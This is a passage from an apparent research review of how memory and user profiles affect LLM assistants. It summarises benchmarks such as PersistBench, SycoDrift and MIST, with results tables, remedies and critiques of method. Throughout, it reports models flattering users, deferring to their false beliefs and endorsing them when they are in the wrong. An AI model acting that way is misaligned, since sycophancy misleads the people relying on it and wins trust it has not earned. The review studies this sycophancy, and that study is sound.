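where s̄ is the average similarity between the embeddings of every pair of answers. Suppose Tom asks three questions about exercise. Without his history, the three pairs of answers have similarities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The average is 0.35, so S = 0.65. With his history, every answer discusses his knee and his blood pressure, and the similarities rise to 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. Now S = 0.50, which is about the fall that plain retrieval caused. However, the formula can't separate needless repetition from a warning that belongs in all three answers, as Tom's knee probably does.

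### What the attention analysis can show

Hu and colleagues also looked for causes. They measured attention, which sets how much a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one, only in Qwen3-8B. After they adjusted for length, tokens from the retrieved memories received more than twice as much attention as tokens from the user's question. They also found that memory systems returned records even when none was relevant. For baiting questions, the records were highly similar to the question, so a similarity threshold would not have removed them.

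The retrieval finding identifies a fault that developers can fix. The attention finding is weaker evidence of a cause, because a token can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer. A better test would reduce the attention on memories and check whether the answers improve. The published example of attention shifting back to the question is also weak evidence, because a filter had already deleted all the memories.

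The prompt's instructions may matter as much as attention. The prompt asks for a personalised and engaging reply where relevant. In one published example, a question about budgeting comes with long notes about adoption, painting and trips to the beach. The prompt then tells the model not to violate any of the user's preferences and to explain how it avoided doing so, which a model will do by mentioning those preferences if it follows the instruction.

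### PersistBench: searching for memories that cause failures

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models with all of a user's memories in the system prompt. It has 200 items on leakage, where a memory from one area of life distorts an answer about another, and 200 on sycophancy. A further 100 items can only be answered well by using a memory, to catch models that avoid mistakes by ignoring memory.

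The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that make models fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four to six memories and a question, three models answered, and a judge scored how badly the memories had affected the answers. The search then varied the most damaging pairs, while still trying some new ones. For leakage and sycophancy, pairs also had to cause failures in three other models. A language model then added unrelated memories, bringing the average to ten per item, and human reviewers removed unrealistic items.

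Pulipaka and colleagues sort the leaks into six types:

- **Injected beliefs:** a user wants help with a story about a young musician, and the answer follows the user's view that stories should teach moral lessons.
- **Matching phrases:** a friend says they need space, in the same words the user's former partner used, and the model treats the friendship like the break-up.
- **A shared word:** a request for deep-sea documentaries brings up the user's fear of deep water.
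- **A shared theme:** a question about welfare and dependency brings up the brother who borrows rent money.
- **Misplaced personal touches:** a user who is nervous about a party gets conversation starters about Lego.
- **Transferred details:** a fictional punk musician acquires the user's typewriter collection.

Some of these are debatable. The user who fears deep water once nearly drowned, and might appreciate a warning before watching the documentaries.

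The sycophancy items pair a neutral question with memories of a strong belief, a claim to expertise or a flattering self-image. In one, a lead engineer who thinks daily meetings are micromanagement asks what to include in a proposal for a team's workflow. Models endorsed the engineer's view instead of giving a balanced one. But an engineer writing a proposal may well want it to reflect their opinion.

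Each model answered every leakage and sycophancy item three times. Pulipaka and colleagues count an item as failed in their headline figures if any of the three answers failed. The table also gives the failure rates for a single answer.

| Model | Leakage, one answer | Leakage, any of three | Sycophancy, one answer | Sycophancy, any of three | Helpful memory missed or partly used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
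| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4% | 36% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 13% | 69.5% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5% | 17.5% | 63% | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18% | 76% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 40% | 68.5% | 83.5% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 95.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55% | 86% | 99% | 100% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 76% | 91% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 models | 28% | 53% | 87% | 98% | 16.5% |

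GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 leaked little, but they also failed to fully use helpful memories more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 used helpful memories without leaking many others, though it was still sycophantic on most of those items. Neither larger models nor reasoning models did consistently better.

The judge probably overstates leakage slightly. In a check of 52 answers, it counted 25 failures and a human annotator counted 20.

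### How a profile narrows what the user is shown

Preference narrowing is harder to notice because the user never sees what the answer left out. The main evidence comes from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, which tested 13 models with no user information, with a profile, with retrieved conversations and with both. The researchers gave the models 100 open-ended requests for advice on behalf of 50 invented people. They pooled all the answers to each request into a list of about 20 options, marked the options that would be useful to each person, and measured what share of these an answer included:

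useful-item recall = useful options included / all useful options

If 10 options would suit Maya and the answer includes 4, its recall is 0.40.

The study also measured irrelevant mention and sycophancy. These are averages over the 13 models, and higher is better:

| Measure | No information | Profile | Retrieved conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant details | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
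| Useful-item recall | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The abstract gives average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%, which are percentage-point differences between the first and last columns, not relative falls. Scores varied widely between models. When given both kinds of information, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 for avoiding irrelevant details and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

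The profile harmed answers more than retrieval did on all three measures, but the setup favoured retrieval. The profile was always in the prompt, while a separate step decided from the question alone whether to retrieve anything. That step probably skipped retrieval for many factual questions, which would explain the score of 95. A developer could use the same kind of check to decide when to include a profile.

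Useful-item recall also has a weakness, because it penalises an answer for every useful option it omits but doesn't reward it for leaving out poor ones. If Maya wants three good suggestions, a short list might serve her better than a long one. More worryingly, the omissions varied with traits such as gender, age and physical health, and the researchers conclude that personalisation amplified stereotypes. A person could miss a useful option because of what the model associates with people like them.

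Stored preferences also affected which side a model took. Reversing a preference in the profile switched 94.8% of the answers to the opposite position. Irrelevant details affected correctness much less, lowering accuracy on standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge by at most 4.3%.

### Do tests designed to bait models overstate the problem?

Benchmarks probably overstate, by a wide margin, how often models use a profile where it does not belong. Hu and colleagues kept an item only if reviewers judged the answer with memory inappropriate compared with the answer without it, so part of the gap in OP-Bench comes from item selection. In PersistBench, requiring pairs to work on further models too raised leakage by about 15 percentage points. The 13-model study added conversations designed to tempt models into personalising.

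A control experiment in PersistBench gives a better idea of the size of this effect. Pulipaka and colleagues replaced the memories in 50 items of each type with memories chosen at random from other items. Leakage fell from 4–59.5% across models to 2–20%, and sycophancy fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. Most of a real user's memories are also irrelevant to any one question, so random pairing is probably closer to ordinary use. The match is imperfect because people do ask about subjects they have discussed before.

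Some of the measured sycophancy doesn't come from memory. When five models answered without memories, the judge still failed about 30% of their answers on average. The judge had access to the user's beliefs, so it may have marked an answer as deferential when it agreed with those beliefs by chance. Outside these tests, which are designed to elicit sycophancy, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

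Newer models still over-personalise in *PersonaMem-v3*, a benchmark by Jiang and colleagues with more realistic histories. Systems scored between 75% and 87% for restraint on general questions that need no personalisation. GPT-5.5 scored 85% with the full history and 75% with Mem0. Scores were lower, between 38% and 77%, when the system had to avoid mentioning a sensitive event in the user's life.

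Evidence from real conversations is scarce. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) followed 40 people who used an AI diary companion for four months. In 1,872 sessions, a detector flagged 70 moments when the assistant brought up an earlier conversation unprompted, and human reviewers confirmed 66. An LLM judge classified 32 of the 70 flagged references as invited by the user's last message, 29 as tangential and 9 as badly timed. In one session, the assistant opened by asking about the user's child, and the user replied that they had just had a serious fight with their wife. In sessions with badly timed references, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation below the user's own average, though only eight of these sessions had usable ratings.

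Nine badly timed references in 1,872 sessions is a very low rate. The companion much more often failed to recall an earlier conversation when a user brought it up. When the researchers replayed 72 such moments, the companion's model showed that it remembered the subject only 22% to 28% of the time. However, the companion ran on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the detector could find only explicit references, so it would have missed an answer that left out useful options without saying so.

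*Tailored to you* also studied real users, who rated the chatbot's replies as equally appropriate whether it used a memory, survey answers or no personalisation. But in interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user of AI companions reported unwelcome uses of memory every three or four days. Another described a character that kept returning to a painful experience even when the user tried to change the subject. The interviews show that the problem matters to some users, but not how common it is.

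Users may also not know what an assistant has stored. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that, in real logs, ChatGPT made about 95% of 7,051 memory updates without a direct request. Stray facts can therefore easily enter a profile, but the logs don't show how often ChatGPT misused them.

### What the remedies cost in useful personalisation

**Filtering memories by similarity** reduces leakage and sycophancy, but it can also almost stop the assistant from personalising. Pulipaka and colleagues supplied a memory only if its similarity to the question passed a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 reduced average leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to make full use of a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. This happens because a memory can be essential without resembling the question, as in the example of Tom's swollen knee.

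Having another language model choose the memories had milder effects. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, failures with helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%, and sycophancy barely changed. ENOUGH's option to add no records might also help, but Liu and colleagues tested it on LaMP, not on these failures.

**Reranking, filtering and compressing retrieved memories** raised OP-Bench scores more than they lowered recall. Hu and colleagues tried five methods that process memories before the model answers. The three strongest were a simple instruction to remove irrelevant material, a filter with worked examples, and a method that condenses memories into relevant notes. They raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20 points and lowered LoCoMo scores by up to 8.5. Self-critique and another compression method kept recall stable but raised OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7 points. LoCoMo covers only recall, so the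 loss in personalised advice could be larger or smaller.

The filter with worked examples gave the best result for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0. It raised the overall score from 46 to 66, still below the 83 the model scored without memory. Most of the improvement was on unrelated questions, where the score rose from 48 to 89. The score rose only from 44 to 54 on false facts and from 22 to 27 on false memories.

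How well instructions work depends heavily on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced both failures but suppressed helpful personalisation. An instruction that software had refined using examples of failed answers struck a better balance. It tells the model to sort memories into those that are directly relevant, those that should affect only the tone and those it should ignore, and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts. Most of the benefit came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other three models remained highly sycophantic.

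**Asking the model to reflect first** produced a similar pattern in the 13-model study. Before answering, five of the models had to consider whether they needed the profile and memories. Their average score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 53 to 91, but useful-item recall rose only from 35 to 43, and resistance to sycophancy from 12 to 40. It is easier for a model to drop a remark about hiking from an answer about tax than to restore options that the profile has already led it to overlook. The study didn't test whether reflection also removed personal details that would have improved the answer.

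## Does knowing the user make a model more sycophantic?

In most tests, models are more sycophantic when they have information about the user, but the size of the effect varies widely. OP-Bench and PersistBench found large effects using test items designed to provoke them. Other researchers have tested models on real people's conversations, checked whether the user was right before scoring the answer, or examined how memory systems store what users say.

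### When agreement is warranted

If Tom writes that he should ask his surgeon before he starts running, a model should agree. If he writes that his knee must have healed because it no longer hurts in the morning, agreeing could lead him to injure it. Only the second agreement would be sycophantic, so evaluators need to establish whether the user is right before they can score the answer fairly.

One message can call for both agreement and disagreement. In an example from *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a landlord has ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter has developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to ruin the landlord's ratings by posting reviews from several accounts. A good answer accepts the grievance but objects to the fake reviews. A sycophantic answer offers sympathy and then treats the plan as simply telling people what happened.

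*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of sycophancy. **Agreement sycophancy** is flattering users or siding with them too readily, such as telling a user they did nothing wrong when they let a friend down. **Perspective sycophancy** is excessively adopting the user's viewpoint. For example, a model might explain tax policy from a conservative angle because it has inferred that the user is conservative, without praising them or endorsing anything they said. The user would find this harder to notice because every statement in the answer could be true.

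### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini in place of their usual assistant for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, and their conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens.

The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They adapted the conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where readers had blamed the person asking. In one, a traveller with a visa goes to a hotel during a 17-hour delay and leaves a friend, who has no visa, at the airport.

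Each model answered without context, with a student's conversations, with a memory profile summarised from those conversations, and with unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted one as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the asker had done something wrong. The last three columns show the change in percentage points, with statistically insignificant changes in brackets.

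| Model | Sycophantic without context | Unrelated conversations | User's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | (−0.6) | (+2.1) | +32.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | (+4.9) | (+2.8) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | (−6.3) |

The "+45%" for Gemini in the paper's abstract is a rise of about 45 percentage points in the share of sycophantic answers, from 30% to about 75%. A relative increase of 45% would have taken it only to about 44%. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with a profile in this analysis, but it showed a significant increase of 5.8 points when the researchers analysed all the context types together, so the effect is probably small rather than zero.

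Unrelated conversations also made three of the models more sycophantic. They affected Gemini nearly as much as the student's own conversations did, so most of Gemini's increase may have come from the extra text.

The wording of the prompts may also explain the much larger effect of memory profiles. The prompt that contained the profile included an instruction to base the response on the user's personality traits, while the raw conversations came with no such instruction. The profiles also recorded mainly personality, because the summarising prompt specified it. A profile that listed Tom's diet and his knee operation, with an instruction to use them only where relevant, might have had less effect.

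Some of the askers' supposedly wrong behaviour is also debatable. One declined to watch *The Sound of Music*, and another wanted to leave a Super Bowl party with less than two minutes left and the result settled. The researchers also rewrote the posts, removing details and turning partners into friends, so the Reddit verdicts may no longer fit them. A model that sides with these askers isn't necessarily being sycophantic. The large changes are still worrying, because whether someone was wrong to leave a friend in an airport shouldn't depend on what they had asked a chatbot before.

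### Matching a user's politics

To study perspective sycophancy, Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain one policy the US government could adopt on subjects such as immigration, healthcare and taxes. Students saw an answer written with their conversation history beside one written without it, in random order. They rated from 1 to 4 how closely each answer reflected their political views.

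The history alone made no significant difference. The models had also guessed each student's politics, and the student rated the guess's accuracy from −2 to +2, with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each extra point of accuracy was associated with a rise in how closely the model's answers matched the student's views, by 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A very accurate guess therefore corresponds to an increase of about 0.4 for Claude and 0.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with no guess. Claude's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of the students, and GPT-4.1 Mini's for 71%.

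This evidence is only correlational, although it makes sense that a model has to work out a user's views before it can adopt them. Students whose views were already close to the models' usual answers may have rated everything as a closer match, and the regression doesn't adjust for this. Comparing the two answers in each pair avoids the problem, and those comparisons show the same pattern.

Whether a closer match to the user is sycophantic depends on the request. On election integrity, one answer proposed a national voter ID requirement and another proposed mandatory paper ballots. Either is a reasonable answer to a request for one policy. It would be a problem if someone asked many such questions and saw proposals from only one side.

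### SycoDrift: checking the claim before scoring the answer

Meta's researchers introduced the SycoDrift test set in *From Preference Data to Personalization* in October 2026. It has 3,298 messages written for 953 of the simulated users in PersonaMem-v2. Each message contains a claim that invites agreement, for example about a fact, a moral dispute, the user's abilities or whether the AI has feelings. The researchers labelled the claims in advance as false, contested or impossible to verify. They divided the unverifiable claims into ordinary personal experiences and beliefs that would concern a mental health professional.

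An LLM grader rates each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader counts agreement as inappropriate only when the model failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. Its ratings matched the majority view of three people on 92% of 299 answers, and the experts' view on 93% of another 99.

The researchers tested 14 models with different information before the question. The table shows the average change in inappropriate agreement, compared with no information.

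| Information before the question | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| User's profile | +7.0 |
| Another person's profile | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Unrelated conversation about mathematics, science and coding | −1.5 |
| User's past conversations | +1.7 |
| Another person's past conversations | +2.2 |
| User's profile, then the unrelated conversation | +2.4 |
| User's profile, then the user's past conversations | +3.5 |

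Adding the user's profile raised the average sycophancy rate by 6.97 points, from about 21.6% to 28.5%. The rate rose for all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Unlike in Jain and colleagues' experiment, extra text alone didn't cause the increase, since the unrelated conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement even when it came from somebody else. This suggests that chatting about someone's life makes models more agreeable in general, while a profile makes them more agreeable through what it reveals about the user.

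The evidence on profiles is less clear than it looks, because the comparison profile described someone who differed from the user as much as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. The questions were also written for the user, so the user's own profile was more likely to be relevant. A profile of someone similar to the user might have raised agreement too.

Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement most in a new chat, where an assistant with memory usually has a profile but no conversation yet. The increase was smaller when conversations, which ran to 32,000 tokens, came between the profile and the question. It was 3.9 points with the unrelated conversation and 1.8 points with the user's own conversations. The model may give less weight to a distant profile, or the user's conversations may already contain much of the same information.

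How the user phrased the claim mattered more than whether the model had a profile. Without personalisation, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed to want validation and 14.0% of those from users who invited criticism.

The researchers describe the experiment as a stress test, because real profiles are sparser than synthetic ones and many real questions don't involve a doubtful claim. They also turned off extended reasoning in all 14 models, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

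### Why a stored memory can be worse than the conversation

A memory system may store what the user believes without the assistant's correction. Suppose Tom tells an assistant that his knee has healed, since it doesn't hurt in the morning. The assistant explains that this isn't enough evidence, but Tom isn't convinced. If the system stores only "User believes his knee has healed", the model will later receive Tom's belief without the assistant's explanation.

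*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MIST to test this, with 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on everyday moral choices. For each question, a language model generated a misconception that would lead to a particular wrong answer. Two models then wrote a short conversation, one as a user defending the misconception and the other as an assistant politely correcting it.

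Five models answered every question alone, with the full conversation, and with memories extracted by one of three commercial systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. The measure is

sycophancy = answers that switch to the user's wrong option / questions the model got right on its own

These are averages of the five models' scores:

| Questions | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
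| Science and medicine | 3.3% | 7.9% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Moral choices | 7.9% | 50.6% | 39.3% | 20.6% |

Memories therefore raised sycophancy a little on science and a great deal on moral choices. The abstract reports increases "across all conditions", but MiniMax 2.5 was slightly less sycophantic on science with MemOS than with the full conversation. The abstract also gives the largest increase as 40%, but Kimi K2.5's increase on moral choices was about 54 percentage points.

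In one case, a parent argued that a nappy change could wait if the baby wasn't crying. Mem0 stored this opinion but none of the assistant's objections, and the model switched to the wrong answer. On average, Mem0 supplied only 47 tokens per moral question.

Several experiments support the idea that missing corrections cause the sycophancy. When the researchers had the assistant push back instead of agreeing, sycophancy on moral choices fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which stores some of what the assistant says. It barely changed with Mem0, which relies mainly on the user's messages (43.7% to 42.1%). But when the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. Ordinary summaries produced less sycophancy than extracted memories at every length tested, so shortening the conversation wasn't itself the problem.

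Telling the model that the text was a memory also made a large difference. On moral choices, the rate was 31.2% when the prompt listed extracted memories as memories and 20.0% when it presented them as an earlier chat. For the full conversation presented as memories, the rate was 21.4%. With a minimal prompt for both, the rate was 27.7% for extracted memories and 12.6% for the full conversation, so extraction made a large difference too.

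Bensal and colleagues work for Writer, an AI vendor, and tested remedies they had proposed themselves, so independent replication would be valuable. The memory systems belong to other companies. The test is also harsher than ordinary use, because the stored opinion is about the same question the model has to answer. Without other guidance, a model might reasonably read that opinion as a hint about which answer the user wants.

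### Preferences that contradict the right answer

Another team at Writer (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested an even more direct conflict in *The Price of Agreement*. They asked eight models questions about companies' finances and, for each question, generated user beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that pointed away from the correct answer.

On one of the paper's two benchmarks, average accuracy fell from about 84% to 38% when the prompt contained these details. The paper's tables give two different scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and using the other one would raise the 38% to 40%. Accuracy was 83% when neutral text was added instead, so the extra length didn't cause the drop. Fewer than half of the models' answers mentioned the influence of the user's preferences.

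Personal details lowered accuracy more than open disagreement did for most of the models. GPT-5.2 scored 87% when a user rejected its answer and proposed a wrong one, but 49% when the contrary preferences were in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception on the second benchmark, where its accuracy stayed at about 65% with or without the preferences.

These figures show how badly a profile can mislead a model, but not how often this happens. Some answers counted as errors may be reasonable personalisation. For example, a user who prefers a different way of calculating a financial ratio may want a different number, though the model should still make clear which method it used.

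### Does the effect depend on the model's role?

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Kelley and Riedl (2026), *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They separate an answer's emotional tone from how readily the model disagrees with the user. A model could respond warmly to Tom's frustration and still tell him not to run.

Researchers gave nine models 500 invented personas, assembled at random from details such as age, education and personality. GPT-4o-mini compared answers written with and without a persona, and a result of 50% means no difference between them.

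When users asked for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of comparisons and more hedged in 70.0%. But it was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8%, so the models challenged users more when given a persona. On conflicts from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues also used, the personalised answers were again warmer and more hedged, but they were no more likely to excuse the user, and none of the nine models significantly changed how it assigned blame.

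Debates gave a different result. The model argued for a position, then the user simply agreed or disagreed. The personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons. In a check with one model, demographic details alone made it more open, while neutral text had no effect.

Kelley and Riedl attribute this to the role the model takes. An adviser is expected to diagnose problems, so personal details give it reasons to question the user. A debating partner is more like a peer, and personal details may make it more concerned with getting along. This explanation is plausible, but the advice and debate tests also used different questions and measures. A stronger test would change only the role.

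Questioning the user more isn't always better, either. The personas were random, so a model might have blamed someone's work problem on an unrelated personality trait. Similarly, an adviser who blamed Tom's swollen knee on anxiety would not serve him better.

In ten-round debates with one model, telling the model its opponent's persona didn't significantly change how often it abandoned its position. The model did so more often only when the opponent also used personal experience in the arguments, which multiplied the odds of abandonment by about 2.4. Those arguments may have been more persuasive for good reasons, so this isn't clear evidence that knowing the user caused sycophancy.

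### Why the effects differ so much

| Test | What the model knew | What was measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and Riedl, Reddit conflicts | A random persona | Which answer blames the user less | No significant change |
| SycoDrift | The user's profile | Failure to challenge a doubtful claim | +7 points |
| Jain and colleagues | The user's personality, with an instruction to use it | No criticism of the user | −6 to +45 points |
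| MIST, science | The user's misconception | Switching to the user's wrong answer | +2 to +5 points above the full conversation |
| MIST, moral choices | The user's opinion on the question | Switching to the user's wrong answer | +13 to +43 points above the full conversation |
| Zhao and colleagues | Preferences that contradict the answer | Accuracy | About −45 points |

The effects tend to be larger when the information about the user is directly relevant to the answer. A random persona had no effect on blame, and another person's profile had almost no effect in SycoDrift. A general profile had a modest effect, and the user's opinion on the question itself could have a very large one.

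Sycophancy also depends on the type of question. Science questions have answers that strong models know, and Bensal and colleagues found almost no sycophancy on a set of mathematics problems that the models could nearly always solve. Moral questions leave more room for the user's opinion. Finance questions also have definite answers, but the preferences in that test may have changed how the models interpreted the questions.

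These definitions of sycophancy differ. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, telling someone who left a party early "You weren't wrong" counts as sycophantic, even if many people would agree with it. SycoDrift doesn't count agreement as sycophantic when the claim is sound. MIST doesn't measure tone, so a flattering answer passes if it picks the right option.

How much a model's rate of siding with the asker can rise also depends on how high it is without any context. GPT-4.1 Mini sided with the asker in 73% of answers without context, so its rate could rise by at most 27 percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's could rise by up to 70. Kelley and Riedl tested none of the five models that Jain and colleagues used, which may be another reason why the two studies' results on the Reddit conflicts differ.

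Finally, the judges make mistakes. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three annotators on 81.5% of the Reddit answers, and the annotators agreed with one another only 75.2% of the time. Random errors would make a real effect look smaller, but a judge that consistently misread hedged answers could bias the result in either direction. MIST avoids this by using multiple-choice questions.

### What reduces sycophancy

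The most successful remedy in MIST was to keep the assistant's side of the conversation. Bensal and colleagues compared three changes to Mem0: adding a warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions, including the assistant's messages when extracting memories, and replacing the memories with a summary of both sides. The last column shows accuracy on a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo, which checks whether the system still remembered ordinary facts.

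| Method | Sycophancy on moral choices | Accuracy on moral choices | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 56.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning about memories | 26.5% | 69.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included | 20.3% | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides | 12.8% | 83.0% | 75.7% |

The summary cut sycophancy by more than two thirds without harming recall, but the rate was still about twice the 6.1% the same model scored with the full conversation. The researchers don't recommend the method as a finished product, because it can't update old summaries when new information contradicts them.

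To make Mem0 read the assistant's messages, the researchers relabelled them as the user's, so the system often recorded the misconception and its correction as one muddled opinion. A better version would record who said what. Tom's memory could read, "Tom thinks his knee has healed because it doesn't hurt in the morning. The assistant advised him to check with his surgeon." Nobody has yet tested such a version.

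For the finance questions, Zhao and colleagues had another model remove biased preferences before the main model answered. This raised average accuracy from 38% to 65%, still well below the original 84%. The filter was poor at recognising technical preferences as biased. Labelling the information with a reliability score helped some models, but training a model on examples with misleading preferences didn't make it robust.

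A system could also leave the profile out when a question calls for a verdict on the user's claim. SycoDrift suggests this but doesn't test it. Omitting the profile would suit a question such as whether Maya was wrong to miss a friend's wedding, but it could be dangerous for Tom, whose profile contains the reason he shouldn't run.

Jain and colleagues suggest comparing the personalised answer with one written without context, so that the system could keep the profile. If the two answers reached different conclusions, the model could check whether a relevant fact explained the difference. Tom's operation would justify a different answer about running, but his confidence that he has healed would not. The model would have to write at least one extra answer for each question checked, and it would still have to distinguish facts from beliefs.

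## How does personalisation affect users' trust, and is that trust warranted?

Suppose Tom's assistant remembers his knee operation. He may trust it more or less than it deserves. Trust is an attitude, such as believing that the assistant is competent and honest, while reliance is behaviour, such as going for a run because the assistant said it was safe. Whether either is warranted depends on how good the answers are. A profile could make Tom more trusting without improving the answers, or it could improve the answers but make the assistant seem so intrusive that he ignores them.

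Few experiments have varied personalisation and measured its effect on trust. Research on other technologies suggests that personalisation should increase trust. For example, *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people trusted health advice and product recommendations more when they were personalised. Recent experiments with language models haven't shown the same increase.

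### Experiments that vary what the assistant knows

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK whether an invented city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for a flood-barrier project. Participants decided and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to a GPT-5.4 assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but for half of the participants it explained them through their own job, studies or hobbies. The researchers also varied the assistant's tone, with praise and emojis in the warm version.

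Neither tailoring nor warmth significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant. The plain version, which had neither, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone weakened this effect by about 7 points, but tailoring and warmth together were about as persuasive as the plain version. Tailored answers were also longer, and the effect of tailoring alone was no longer significant after adjustment for length and readability. The added analogies may have diluted the arguments.

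Many people changed their decision whichever version they used. After the conversation, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it approved it. This doesn't show that their decisions got worse, because the scenario had no right answer. Nobody read the same arguments from another source, so the arguments may have mattered more than the assistant. The tailoring was also superficial, since it changed the explanation but not the advice. Tom would have a better reason to trust an assistant that changed its advice because of his knee.

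*Tailored to you*, from Google DeepMind, tested more realistic personalisation. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships. Depending on their group, the chatbot had summaries of their earlier sessions, a profile based on a survey, or no information about them. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it made no significant difference to how competent, useful or creepy they found the chatbot, or how close they felt to it. Ratings of competence, usefulness and closeness rose over the five days in all three groups.

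The researchers also tested over-reliance by having the AI suggest new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. All three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions. The group whose chatbot had memory accepted, on average, about 0.5 more of the plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

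After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know the user too early may feel intrusive. But the memory chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its knowledge of the user can't explain the result in that group. As the researchers acknowledge, the personalised chatbots had different instructions, which may be the cause.

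Privacy matters more when an AI agent acts for the user, because it can pass on what it knows. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), 450 people in the US provided real personal information, including details they wanted to keep from the others in a group chat. An agent then represented them in a simulated chat with colleagues or relatives. Compared with an agent that had all their information, participants' trust was 0.97 points higher in one that had none and 0.88 points higher in one that had only what they were willing to share. Limiting the agent to that information therefore avoided most of the loss of trust.

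The loss was also smaller when the agent worked alone but asked for approval before sending anything that might be sensitive. People using this version felt more in control and were better at spotting leaks than those who had to approve every message. Constant requests may have made the second group less attentive.

### Agreement can increase trust when the user is wrong

Research on sycophancy provides the clearest evidence that trust can be misplaced. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

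They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other. Those whose behaviour the model endorsed became about one point more convinced that they were right, on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

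They also trusted the model more. In the imagined conflicts that tested tone and in the live chats, they rated its capability 6–8% higher and its integrity 6–9% higher. They said they were 13% more likely to return to it, and often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism lowering trust.

Cheng and colleagues varied sycophancy, not profiles, so their results apply to personalisation only by inference. Jain and colleagues found that profiles often make models more sycophantic. Because sycophancy increases trust, a profile might increase users' trust in answers that are less trustworthy, but no experiment has tested all of these steps together.

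A rough calculation suggests the average effect on trust would be hard to detect. In SycoDrift, adding a profile produced about 7 more inappropriate agreements per 100 messages. In the live chats, sycophancy raised ratings of the model's integrity by 0.45 points. If every extra agreement had that effect, the average rating would rise by 0.07 × 0.45, or about 0.03 points. Almost all users would be unaffected, but a few would trust the model more because it had endorsed their mistake.

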